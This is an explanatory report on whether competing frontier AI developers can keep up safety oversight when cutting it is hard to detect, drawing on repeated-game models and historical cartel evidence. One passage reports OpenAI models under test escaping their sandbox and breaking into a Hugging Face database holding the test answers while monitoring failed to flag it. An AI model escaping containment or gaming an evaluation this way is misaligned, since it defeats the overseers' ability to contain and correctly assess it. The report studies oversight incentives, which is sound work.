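# Whether AI competitors can cooperate on safety when weakened oversight is hard to detect

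## What weakened oversight is, and why hidden defection threatens cooperation

A handful of companies develop frontier AI, the most capable models, and compete for customers, researchers and computing power. The governments behind them also compete. Yet several company leaders say they favour more caution. In 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed slowing frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, President Donald Trump then produced a document in which these three companies, along with Google, Meta and Nvidia, promised to "self-police".

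Much of what such a promise covers is hard for outsiders to see. A developer can shorten its tests, let fewer people check the work of its AI systems or run a model with the safeguards off, and its rivals may not find out for months, if at all. A company that suspects its rivals of doing this has less reason to accept the burden of being cautious itself. On a pessimistic view, competitors will race to weaken oversight even if none of them wants to. Alternatively, the outcome may depend on how much competitors can see of one another's conduct, in which case better evidence could change it.

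### What oversight consists of

Oversight here means the testing, human review, monitoring and safeguards that a developer uses to check and limit its AI systems. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company oversees a model through three stages. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. OpenAI then releases it to the public. The model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and automated monitors look for misbehaviour in its actions and written reasoning throughout.

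Oversight also includes rules about when to stop development or deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "High" and "Critical" capability levels. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently" minimized the risks, and at the Critical level the requirement also covers development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

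All of this takes money and time. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and had the answers to the test. OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A competitor that skipped these steps would save roughly that much and avoid the delay.

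### Three ways to weaken it

The simplest way to weaken oversight is to cut safety margins. A margin is how much more evidence of safety a developer requires than the least it could get by with. It shrinks when testers get less time or attack the model less hard, or when managers interpret a phrase like "sufficiently minimized" loosely. Published test results may look much the same whether or not the margin has shrunk. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that at a briefing in September 2026, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, judged from recent incidents that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not reflect how they had actually been using the model.

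A developer can also weaken oversight by reducing human review. AI systems now produce most of the material that people would have to check. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* cites Anthropic's finance chief for the figure in the title and gives 75% for Google. Reading it all is slow. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarizes a study of more than 700 software companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard. After coding agents arrived, the volume of code rose by 30%, and the average time between submitting a change and merging it rose by 49%. Most of these companies are ordinary software firms, so the figures apply only roughly to AI developers. But AI developers face a similar temptation to cut review, since they could recover that time by approving more changes without close checking.

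Oversight can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a developer needs and the oversight it achieves. This gap can widen because output grows faster than the number of reviewers, and outsiders have no routine way to measure it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report what share of changes to their training pipelines a human expert reviews, and whether their models typically work without human direction for seconds, hours or days. It also notes that there is no standard procedure for reporting on internal models.

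The remaining way to weaken oversight is to deploy less-constrained systems, especially inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal models often have fewer restrictions. The users are employees, the company controls the environment, and "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, are more useful to researchers. Internal models may also be allowed to run code or launch training runs, which no customer's version is allowed to do.

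Testers often have to remove a model's refusals to find out what it can do, so removing them is not in itself a breach. Oversight weakens when the containment and monitoring that should replace refusals are also missing. In the Hugging Face case, Gioino reports, OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing.

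Kwon and Casper hold that internal deployment produces no outside signals, whereas a released product brings user reports, independent research and press coverage. Their claim now seems slightly too strong. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the public learned of two sets of unreleased OpenAI models within about a week, because the models had misbehaved and OpenAI disclosed it. But such evidence comes after the damage, and much of it comes from the company under suspicion.

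| Way of weakening oversight | What outsiders may see | What usually stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting safety margins | Published test results; the text of the safety policy; later failures of a released model | Time spent on tests, tests skipped, internal advice overruled |
| Reducing human review | Company statements about how much code AI writes; accounts by departing staff | The share of changes a person read, and how closely |
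| Deploying less-constrained systems | For released models, user reports and independent tests; for internal ones, incidents and disclosures | Which internal models exist, what they have permission to do, which safeguards are off |

Outside evaluators can sometimes see what is in the right-hand column. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. But each company could redact its own information and could withdraw without a public announcement, so a rival reading the report learned less than METR did.

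### Quiet defection and open retreat

Quiet defection is weakening oversight below an agreed or promised level in a way that rivals and regulators do not readily see. It is easy to confuse with open retreat, which is publicly announcing a weaker commitment, as Anthropic did when it revised its safety policy in 2026.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes the companies as having "quietly" backed away. This report does not count the weakening of a public policy as quiet, even if the company draws little attention to it, because any competitor can compare the old text with the new.

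A company that openly weakens its oversight can do a lot of harm. It may lower the standard that everyone regards as normal, and if it makes its promises vaguer, later cuts are harder to identify as breaches. But rivals can see the change and respond to it. Hidden defection prevents that, and it also makes it hard for companies that are behaving well to show that they are.

### What concealment does to the incentives

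Game theory can model this effect precisely with two developers, A and B. Each can keep its oversight at the agreed level (cooperate) or weaken it (defect). The first number in each pair in the table is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs are conventionally labelled T for the temptation to defect alone (here 4), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff of cooperating alone (0). Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play once, both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by cooperating.

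The argument here depends heavily on R ranking above P, which may not hold. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players do better in any single round than two safe ones, 2 against 1. Only the risk that unsafe players build up over the whole race can reverse this order. Two players who are always safe expect 59 in total, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so mutual safety is better once the risk of disaster passes about 13%. Developers who think the danger is below the equivalent threshold in their own industry face no dilemma, because they prefer a race to mutual safety.

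Suppose both developers do prefer mutual caution and interact repeatedly. Each can then adopt a permanent trigger strategy, keeping oversight up until evidence of a defection appears and then weakening it for good. Let q be the probability that a defection in a given period produces such evidence. Assume for now that both developers see any evidence that appears, and that there are no false alarms. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a developer gives to the next period relative to this one.

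Cooperating for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which sums to R/(1−δ). A developer that defects once gets T now. From the next period on it faces permanent mutual defection, worth P/(1−δ), with probability q, and undisturbed cooperation, worth R/(1−δ), with probability 1−q. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\bigl[qP + (1-q)R\bigr]$$

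Subtracting δR/(1−δ) from both sides and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{q\,(R-P)}$$

The numerator on the right is the one-off gain from defecting. The denominator contains the loss in each later period if punishment follows, multiplied by the probability that it does. Checking a single defection is enough, because a developer that gets away with one faces the same choice in the next period.

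With the payoffs in the table the right-hand side is 1/(2q), and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1+2q).

| Detection probability q | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds | Average number of periods a persistent defector lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 (0.33) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 (0.50) | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5/6 (0.83) | 10 |
| 0.01 | 50/51 (0.98) | 100 |

When every defection is detected, even a very impatient developer cooperates. When only one in ten is detected, a developer cooperates only if δ, the weight it gives the next period relative to the present one, is at least five-sixths. If a period is a year, that means discounting the future by no more than 20% a year. δ also has to reflect the chance that there is no next period, because somebody has won or gone bankrupt, so the condition is harder for an established firm to meet than it sounds. A developer that gives next year's profits a weight of 0.95,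 and sees a 15% chance that the contest will be over by then, has an effective δ of about 0.81. It would maintain its oversight if half of all defections were detected, but not if only one in ten were.

Wolitzky's MIT lectures, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (2024), work through the same game with every payoff lower by one, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Without false alarms, his condition for the trigger strategy reduces to the one above. He treats the numbers in the table as averages and assumes that a developer's actual earnings in a given period reveal nothing about its rival's conduct beyond what the common signal does. Otherwise, a developer could detect defection by noticing that it got 0 instead of 3. The assumption is plausible for AI, because a company that loses ground to a competitor cannot easily tell whether the competitor skipped its safety tests or had a better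 idea.

### Who sees what

The derivation assumed that both developers see the same evidence. Wolitzky gives the standard classification of what players in a repeated game can observe.

Under perfect monitoring, every player sees exactly what every other player did. Published safety policies come close to this, since each developer can read the others' policies and see when they change. It is harder to see whether a developer's conduct matches its policy.

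Under imperfect public monitoring, all players see the same unreliable signal. Tom's Hardware reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left in 2026 and argued in *The Atlantic* that the company's safety culture was broken. Every rival could read the essay, but none could be sure how reliably it indicated weak safety practices, because a departing employee may judge too harshly and a company with worse habits may have no such critic.

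Under private monitoring, each player sees its own unreliable signal and does not know what the others saw. For example, two developers might each hire an engineer from a third. One engineer says that code review there has lapsed, the other says it is as strict as ever, and neither employer knows what its competitor has heard. This is the hardest case to analyse, which Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes to the players' lack of shared information. A trigger strategy needs both sides to know when it has been triggered. If only one developer has seen the bad signal and starts to punish, the punishment looks to the other like an unprovoked defection.

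### Safety as a collective action problem

The application of this reasoning to AI companies owes much to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI. The paper starts from the observation that careful development takes time and money, and that losing time does more harm to a company if being first brings a lasting advantage. If one company cuts its safety spending to move up in the race, the others cut theirs to keep their places, and all end up in much the same order with riskier products. The paper calls this a collective action problem, meaning that everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early. According to the paper, the most plausible reason they don't race to the bottom in this way is that regulation,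 liability and customers penalize them for unsafe products. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI.

They named five factors that favour cooperation: high trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain if everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain from defecting alone, and a large shared loss if everyone defects. The factors come from comparing the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting. A developer that believes its rival will cooperate with probability p should cooperate when pR + (1−p)S is greater than pT + (1−p)P. With the payoffs used above, cooperating yields 3p and defecting yields 3p + 1, so no amount of trust is enough in a single round. The payoffs also have to change, and repeated dealings can change them. The paper adds that if AI progress is fast enough, development may resemble a game played once.

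Customers can change the payoffs too. Suppose they turn away from a developer that has defected alone, reducing its payoff by 1.5. The payoff from defecting alone then falls from 4 to 2.5, and a developer does better by cooperating if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

Askell and colleagues wrote that it was "far from a foregone conclusion" that such problems would arise or persist, and they recommended more openness so that companies could earn trust. They also acknowledged that their analysis makes the simplifying assumption that each company perfectly understands what the other is doing. In practice, they noted, it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, and a company may defect unintentionally. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If customers find out about a lone defection only one time in ten, the expected penalty falls from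 1.5 to 0.15. Defecting alone then yields 3.85, and in a single round a developer does better by defecting even if it is certain that its rival will cooperate.

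## Secret price cuts in cartels: cooperation when everyone sees the same unreliable signal

Economists developed much of the theory of hidden defection by studying cartels, groups of competing sellers that agree to keep prices high. Although society usually wants a cartel to fail and would want an agreement on AI safety to last, the members of both face the same problem. Each member profits when the others comply, and profits more if it secretly breaks the agreement.

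### Telling a secret discount from bad luck

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, concluded that enforcing a cartel consists mainly of detecting secret discounts. Suppose several firms have agreed on a price well above their costs. If one openly charges less, the others match it and the advantage disappears. If it secretly gives a discount to one large customer, it wins that customer's business and still profits from the sale. A cartel that is bad at detecting such discounts has to keep its price close to the competitive level, so that its members have little to gain by cheating. AI developers that are similarly bad at detecting each other's weakened oversight could probably sustain only an agreement that requires slightly more oversight than each would choose alone.

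Firms rarely see their rivals' discounts directly. They notice customers leaving, but customers also leave for ordinary reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the firm's problem to gambling with a die that may be loaded. A player who expects to lose about 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20 might just be unlucky, since this happens about one time in twelve with a fair die. Losing 400 rounds in 1,000 would leave little doubt, but by then the player has lost a lot of money.

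Stigler calculated how far a cheat could go before its rivals had statistical grounds for suspicion. One of his examples has ten sellers and 100 regular customers, nine in ten of whom normally stay with their supplier. If each rival looks only at its own lost customers, the cheat can increase its sales by about 50%. If the nine rivals pool their figures, the limit falls to about 29%. But Stigler pointed out that the cheat may be among the firms supplying the pooled figures.

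He also worked out how the risk of exposure grows with the number of discounts. If there is a 1% chance that some rival hears of any one discount, the chance that a rival hears of at least one out of n is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 63% for 100 discounts and over 99.99% for 1,000. Cartel members should therefore give secret discounts to a few large customers and charge the small ones full price. By the same arithmetic, an AI developer could more easily conceal a cut in oversight that five managers know about than one that hundreds of engineers know about. But the formula assumes that leaks are independent, and employees who have all signed the same confidentiality agreement may all stay silent.

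Stigler tested his theory on advertising rates, company profits and steel prices, and judged the results to be favourable but not strong support.

### Price wars without cheating

Stigler said little about what firms should do when the evidence is ambiguous. If they ignore it, cheating is profitable, but the cartel won't last long if they abandon it at the first bad sign. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) showed that a cartel can survive by responding to ambiguous evidence with temporary price wars.

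In their model, the firms sell an identical product and choose how much of it to produce. No firm sees how much the others produce. All of them see the market price, which falls when total output rises but also when demand happens to be weak. This is a case of imperfect public monitoring. The cartel works as follows:

1. The firms agree to restrict their output, and they choose a trigger price.
2. While the market price stays at or above the trigger, each firm keeps to its restricted output.
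3. When the price falls below the trigger, every firm produces as much as it would under ordinary competition. This lasts for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price in the meantime.
4. The firms then return to restricted output.

A firm that overproduces sells more today, but it also lowers the price slightly. That makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger and start a price war, in which every firm loses, including the one that cheated. The firms set their output, the trigger and the length of the price war so that the expected loss cancels the gain from producing slightly more, which leaves no firm with a reason to cheat.

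Price wars still occur, because demand is sometimes weak enough to push the price below the trigger. Every firm knows that the low price was bad luck, since none of them had a reason to overproduce, but they start the price war anyway. If they ignored the low price, a firm could overproduce the next time without risking a price war, and the others would have no reason to trust it. Once the price war has begun, a firm that held back its output alone would lose money.

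In Green and Porter's model, price wars are part of how a working cartel deters its members from secretly cutting prices, though economists had often interpreted them as a sign that a cartel was breaking down. An outsider would find similar behaviour among AI developers hard to interpret. If several developers relaxed their oversight for a while after a worrying leak about one of them, their informal agreement might have collapsed or might be working as they intended.

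### What false alarms cost

The two-developer game introduced earlier shows how much this can lower the developers' payoffs. The payoffs are the same, T = 4, R = 3 and P = 1, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Both developers still see the same signal, and a defection still makes it bad with probability q. But now the signal can also be bad when neither has defected, with false-alarm probability f. After a bad signal, both weaken their oversight permanently.

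Let V be the total value of cooperating. A developer that cooperates gets R now. In the next period cooperation continues with probability 1−f, and with probability f permanent mutual defection begins, which is worth P/(1−δ):

$$V = R + \delta\left[(1-f)\,V + f\,\frac{P}{1-\delta}\right]$$

A developer that defects once gets T now and faces the same two futures, but the probability of the bad one is q instead of f. Cooperation is the better choice if the gain from defecting is no larger than the extra risk multiplied by what is at stake:

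$$T-R \;\le\; \delta\,(q-f)\left[V-\frac{P}{1-\delta}\right]$$

Solving the first equation shows that the term in square brackets equals (R−P)/(1−δ(1−f)). The condition becomes

$$(T-R)\,\bigl(1-\delta(1-f)\bigr) \;\le\; \delta\,(q-f)\,(R-P)$$

With f = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the left side is 0.145 and the right side is 0.81, so cooperation holds. But its average value per period, (1−δ)V, falls from 3 to about 2.38, because a false alarm occurs on average once every 20 periods and the first one ends cooperation for good.

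With q = 0.1, the right side falls to 0.09 and cooperation fails. Without false alarms, the same detection probability would have been enough to sustain cooperation. The table shows other combinations.

| q | f | Left side | Right side | Does cooperation hold? | Average value per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 | Yes | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.810 | Yes | 2.38 |
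| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.090 | No | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.162 | Yes | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.460 | 0.180 | No | 1.00 |

For cooperation to hold, q has to exceed f by a large enough gap. The gap has to be larger when false alarms are more common, because they make cooperation less valuable and so leave a defector with less to lose. With f = 0.01 a gap of about 0.06 is enough, but with f = 0.4 it has to be about 0.26. A signal that catches only one defection in ten can therefore support cooperation if it goes off in just 1% of innocent periods, while one that catches half of all defections cannot if it also goes off in 40% of innocent periods. For AI developers, this means that more leaks, rumours and critical essays help only if they are much more likely to appear when a company has weakened its oversight than when it has not.

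### Shorter punishments

Permanent punishment is harsher than it needs to be in this example. Suppose instead that both developers weaken their oversight for L periods after a bad signal and then restore it. The condition for cooperation is now

$$(T-R)\left[1-\delta+\delta f\,(1-\delta^{L})\right] \;\le\; \delta\,(q-f)\,(1-\delta^{L})\,(R-P)$$

With q = 0.5 and f = 0.05, one period of punishment is slightly too short to deter cheating, but two are enough. Cooperation is then worth 2.84 per period instead of 2.38, because a false alarm no longer ends it permanently. If q is 0.1 and f is 0.01, the punishment has to last 11 periods because cheating is so unlikely to trigger it. If q is 0.1 and f is 0.05, no length of punishment deters cheating.

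Even a perfectly chosen length leaves some loss. To deter a developer that gains T−R by defecting and adds only q−f to the risk of punishment, the punishment has to cost at least (T−R)/(q−f). Innocent developers pay that cost with probability f in every period. The most that cooperation can be worth is therefore

$$R-\frac{f\,(T-R)}{q-f}$$

This is about 2.89 when q = 0.5 and f = 0.05. The discount factor does not appear in the formula, so with this kind of punishment, developers would need a better signal to recover the difference, however patient they were.

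These calculations treat q and f as fixed, but a group can also choose how bad a signal has to be before it reacts. The economists Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti studied this choice for cartels in 1986. In a passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce explains that reacting to more signals with a milder punishment generally wastes value, because the wider set of signals separates good from bad behaviour less well. It is usually better to react severely, but only to strong evidence.

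### Evidence from a railway cartel

The best-known test of the theory concerns the Joint Executive Committee, a group of railways that carried freight, mainly grain, from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s. Cartels were still legal in the United States, and the committee set an official rate and gave each railway a share of the traffic. In an MIT lecture, Ellison (2022) says the railways hired a consultant, Albert Fink, whose staff counted the wagons leaving Chicago. The wagons carried the railways' names, so his staff could easily measure how much each railway shipped, but prices were harder to observe because a railway could secretly offer a shipper a lower rate.

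Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used 328 weeks of data, from 1880 to 1886, on the official rate and the tonnage of grain. The rate varied between 12.5 and 40 cents per 100 pounds. Some of this variation had causes unrelated to the cartel, such as the fall in demand for rail transport whenever the Great Lakes were free of ice and ships carried grain more cheaply. Porter therefore estimated demand and pricing together, and allowed pricing to switch between unobserved cooperative and price-war states. He rejected the hypothesis that pricing never switched.

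Porter estimated that the railways were in a price war in about 28% of weeks, according to Ellison's lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition* (2022). Mariuzzo and Walsh replicated the analysis in *Deterministic Demand Cycles in Cartel Price Data* and found that mark-ups were a little over 40% higher in cooperative periods than in price wars. The breakdowns came in clusters. Porter's method classed the cartel as stable for all 52 weeks of both 1880 and 1883, but for only 26 weeks of 1881 and 26 of 1885, according to a table in Mariuzzo and Walsh's *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (2013).

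Green and Porter used similar figures to illustrate their theory. If the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger each week and a price war lasts ten weeks, the cartel cooperates for an average of 40 weeks between price wars and spends a fifth of its time in them.

Porter's result shows that the railways switched between two kinds of pricing, but not why. The theory requires that suspicious signals set off the price wars, so Ellison (1994) looked for such signals in the same data. He found that price wars came in continuous stretches, as the theory predicts. They were somewhat more likely to start when demand had been unexpectedly low or when one railway had carried an unusually large share of the traffic, but these effects were only marginally significant and too weak to have deterred cheating. He also found signs that some railways had secretly cut their rates, which no firm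 does in Green and Porter's equilibrium. Ellison suggests in his slides that the cartel may not have been well designed, though he may also have misdated the price wars or missed a stronger trigger.

Later work has not settled the question. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) found that unexpected movements in the New York price of grain preceded the breakdowns, and that unusual market shares did not explain them. This fits the idea that the railways were reacting to shared bad luck. *The JEC Revisited* puts more weight on debt, arguing that indebted firms are less likely to keep an agreement. It compares the railways with a cartel of express companies from the same period, which had no debts and no breakdowns. The railway case is good evidence that competitors can resume cooperation repeatedly after it fails, but weaker evidence that they were following anything as precise as a trigger strategy.

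### Sales reports, compensation and audits

Cartels could also try to improve the signal. Members of the Joint Executive Committee received weekly figures on how much each railway had carried and how far this differed from its allotted share. Mariuzzo and Walsh add that the committee managed clearing arrangements between railways that had carried more than their share and those that had carried less.

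Some later cartels used similar methods, even though they were illegal and had to hide their records. *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) reports that firms in the citric acid cartel that sold more than their quota had to buy product from firms that had sold less. Cartels in lysine, zinc phosphate and most vitamins also used some form of compensation. *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2014) reports that exchanging sales figures seems to have been essential to the cartels in citric acid, lysine and graphite electrodes, and that a cartel of sugar refiners met weekly to check on its members. The paper's model suggests that such exchanges can help even when no firm can verify what the others report.

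Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) analysed cartels in which prices are secret but sales are public. They found that members can enforce an agreement by making each firm pay the others in proportion to its sales. The payment works like a tax on output, which removes the reason for offering secret discounts. Unlike a price war, it moves money between members without reducing their combined profit.

In the two-developer game, fines can sustain cooperation when the evidence is good, but not when it is very weak. Suppose that the signal also reveals which developer is under suspicion, and that the suspect pays the other a fine. With q = 0.5 and f = 0.05, a fine of about 2.2 cancels the gain from defecting. Innocent developers sometimes have to pay, but they receive fines as often as they pay them, so cooperation keeps its full value of 3. If q is only 0.1, the fine has to be 20. Continued cooperation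 is worth only 18 more to a developer than permanent mutual defection, so a suspect would let the agreement collapse rather than pay.

Payments also give firms a reason to lie, because a firm that must pay when its sales are high will want to report low sales. Chan and Zhang note that many cartels depended on their members' own figures. One cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' sales reports. Stigler doubted that inspecting a seller's accounts could give more than limited assurance, and thought that cartels ultimately had to learn prices from buyers. But a buyer that disclosed a discount risked losing it, and buyers often invented offers to test rival sellers. An AI developer that relies on reports from a rival's customers, staff or competitors has to allow for similar motives.

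On government contracts, however, a firm could not secretly undercut the cartel without bribing an official, because public agencies opened sealed bids in public and announced every bidder's price. Stigler predicted that collusion would work better against buyers who report prices fully and correctly.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The railways could express their agreement in cents per 100 pounds, but AI developers have no common measure of safety that they could all watch. They can see one another's test results, incidents and leaks, but these measure different things, and the company concerned often decides what to disclose. Stigler expected collusion to be harder when firms had no clear joint policy to agree on, and gave the direction of their research as one example. AI developers would have to decide in advance which events count as bad signals. Otherwise, one of them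 may start punishing the others over an incident they considered minor.

Green and Porter also assumed a stable industry, in which firms know roughly how often bad luck produces a low price. AI developers have no comparable record of how often incidents happen despite careful oversight. More capable models may cause more incidents even if oversight stays the same, which would raise f by an unknown amount. Careful companies would then look careless when judged by old estimates of f.

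The gain from cheating may also last longer in AI. A railway that secretly cut its rates won some extra traffic until the others responded, but an AI developer that skips safety work may gain a lead that its rivals cannot take back by retaliating. The one-off gain T−R therefore understates the temptation to cheat.

Retaliation may also come too late. A trigger strategy deters defection by threatening losses in later periods. If weakened oversight causes a catastrophe, there may be no later period, and punishment would not help the people already harmed. The prospect of a catastrophe could itself deter a developer from defecting, but only to the extent that the developer expects to suffer from it.

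Finally, a price war benefits customers, who pay less while it lasts, but AI developers that punish one another by weakening oversight expose the public to the risk they had agreed to reduce. In the example with two-period punishments, such a punishment would begin after an average of 20 periods of cooperation, even though neither developer had cheated. Fines would avoid this problem, but someone would have to identify the offender and make it pay.

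## When each rival has only its own evidence: private monitoring in theory and in the laboratory

The railways in the Chicago grain cartel all received the same weekly figures, so when one saw grounds for a price war, it knew the others did too. AI developers often have to rely on private monitoring, in which each has evidence that the others lack. Economists had recognized the problem since Stigler's work on secret discounts, but *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* (Sekiguchi, 1997) gave the first proof that players in this position can cooperate almost fully.

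### Why a private warning goes unpunished

This example uses the two developers from the earlier game, with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. In each period, each developer privately receives a signal about the other that is wrong 10% of the time, so q is 0.9 and f is 0.1 in the earlier notation. The errors are independent, so A learns nothing from its own signal about what B has seen.

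Suppose A and B both adopt the permanent trigger strategy. In the first period both maintain their oversight, but A gets a bad signal about B. A knows that B's strategy was to cooperate, so the signal must be a false alarm. There is a 90% chance that B received a good signal about A and will go on cooperating.

If A follows its strategy, it now defects for ever. Permanent mutual defection is worth 1/(1−0.9) = 10. Let D be the value of defecting for ever against a rival that is still cooperating. A gets 4 at once, and B then fails to notice with probability 0.1:

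$$D = 4 + 0.9\,(0.1\,D + 0.9\times 10) \approx 13.3$$

Since B is still cooperating with probability 0.9, punishing gives A an expected payoff of 0.9 × 13.3 + 0.1 × 10, or about 13.0. If A instead ignores the signal, cooperates for one more period and then defects for ever, it can expect about 14.1. So A does better to ignore the signal, and B would do the same in A's place. But if both ignore bad signals, either can weaken its oversight in the first period without being punished, so the trigger strategy doesn't deter them from doing so.

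Green and Porter's firms can punish what they know to be bad luck because they have all seen the same price and each expects the others to start the price war. A has no such expectation about B. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) makes the general point that an equilibrium cannot combine certain cooperation with certain punishment of a single bad signal. *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Sekiguchi, 2000) describes a broader result that Hitoshi Matsushima proved in 1991. If signals are independent and players never randomize, the only equilibria are generally those in which they play every period as they would a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means they always defect.

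### How a little doubt can help

The trigger strategy failed because A was certain that B had cooperated. Sekiguchi removes that certainty by having each player randomize once, before the game begins, between the trigger strategy and defecting for ever. Each player's probability of defecting is set so that the other player is indifferent between the two strategies.

A bad signal in the first period is now informative, because B may be a defector. If errors are much rarer than defectors, A should conclude that B has probably defected, and stop cooperating. Sekiguchi (2000) explains why bad signals remain informative later on. Suppose A has cooperated and seen only good signals for a long time, and then sees a bad one. The signal may be wrong, or B may have wrongly seen A defect one period earlier and begun to punish A. Each explanation requires exactly one error, so they are equally likely.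 A therefore has to put the chance that B has stopped cooperating at one half or more, which is enough to make punishment worthwhile.

With the payoffs used here and almost perfect signals, the probability of starting as a defector must be (3δ−1)/(2δ). This probability is small only if δ is barely above one-third. If δ is 0.9, it is 94%, which leaves hardly any cooperation.

Patient players can get round this by dividing the periods among several separate games, as Aoyagi and colleagues explain. With ten games, for example, periods 1, 11, 21 and so on form the first game, periods 2, 12, 22 and so on form the second, and the discount factor within each game is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The probability of starting as a defector falls to about 7%. But a developer that caught its rival in period 1 would have to wait until period 11 to respond, and meanwhile go on cooperating in the other nine games.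 It is hard to imagine a company doing this.

The idea behind the strategy is more realistic than the strategy itself. Aoyagi and colleagues note that the randomizing can represent a population in which different players follow different fixed strategies. If a few developers never intended to keep the agreement, the others have a reason to take evidence of weakened oversight seriously. Some distrust can therefore help sustain cooperation, because developers who trusted each other completely would dismiss that evidence.

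Cooperation is harder with more players. Obara (1999) showed that the same mixture can work in large groups if monitoring is almost perfect, but players may also need to be more patient. Sekiguchi applied the idea to traders arranged in a circle, each of whom sees only the quality of the goods it receives from one neighbour. A trader that stops making an effort suffers only once the breakdown has travelled round the whole circle. With the payoffs used here, two players need a discount factor above 0.33, three traders need one above 0.58, and six need one above 0.80.

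### Keeping the rival exactly indifferent

Ely and Välimäki (1999; journal version 2002), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found strategies that players can follow without guessing what their rivals have seen. Economists call the result a belief-free equilibrium because each player's strategy is a best reply whatever signals the other has received.

In the two-developer game, such a strategy can be simple. Each developer starts by cooperating and cooperates after every good signal. After a bad signal, it cooperates with probability r and otherwise defects for one period. The value of r must remove the other developer's reason to defect.

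By weakening its oversight for one period, A gains 1. This lowers the probability that B gets a good signal from 0.9 to 0.1. A good signal raises the probability that B cooperates in the next period by 1−r, and B's cooperation is worth 3 to A, whatever A itself is doing. A discounts the next period by 0.9, so it is indifferent when

$$1 = 0.9 \times (0.9-0.1) \times (1-r) \times 3$$

This gives r ≈ 0.54. B reacts only to its latest signal, so A's conduct today has no effect on B beyond the next period. A therefore does equally well by cooperating or defecting in every period and gains nothing by departing from the strategy, and the same is true of B.

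A developer cooperates with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.54, or about 95%, if its rival cooperated in the last period, and with probability of about 58% if its rival defected. In the long run each developer cooperates in about 93% of periods. The average value per period is 2.875, which equals the maximum under the cartel formula for a shared signal with q = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Under these ideal conditions, private evidence therefore leaves the developers no worse off than a shared signal would.

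| Error rate | Probability of cooperating after a bad signal | Long-run cooperation | Average value per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62 | 99% | 2.99 |
| 5% | 0.59 | 97% | 2.94 |
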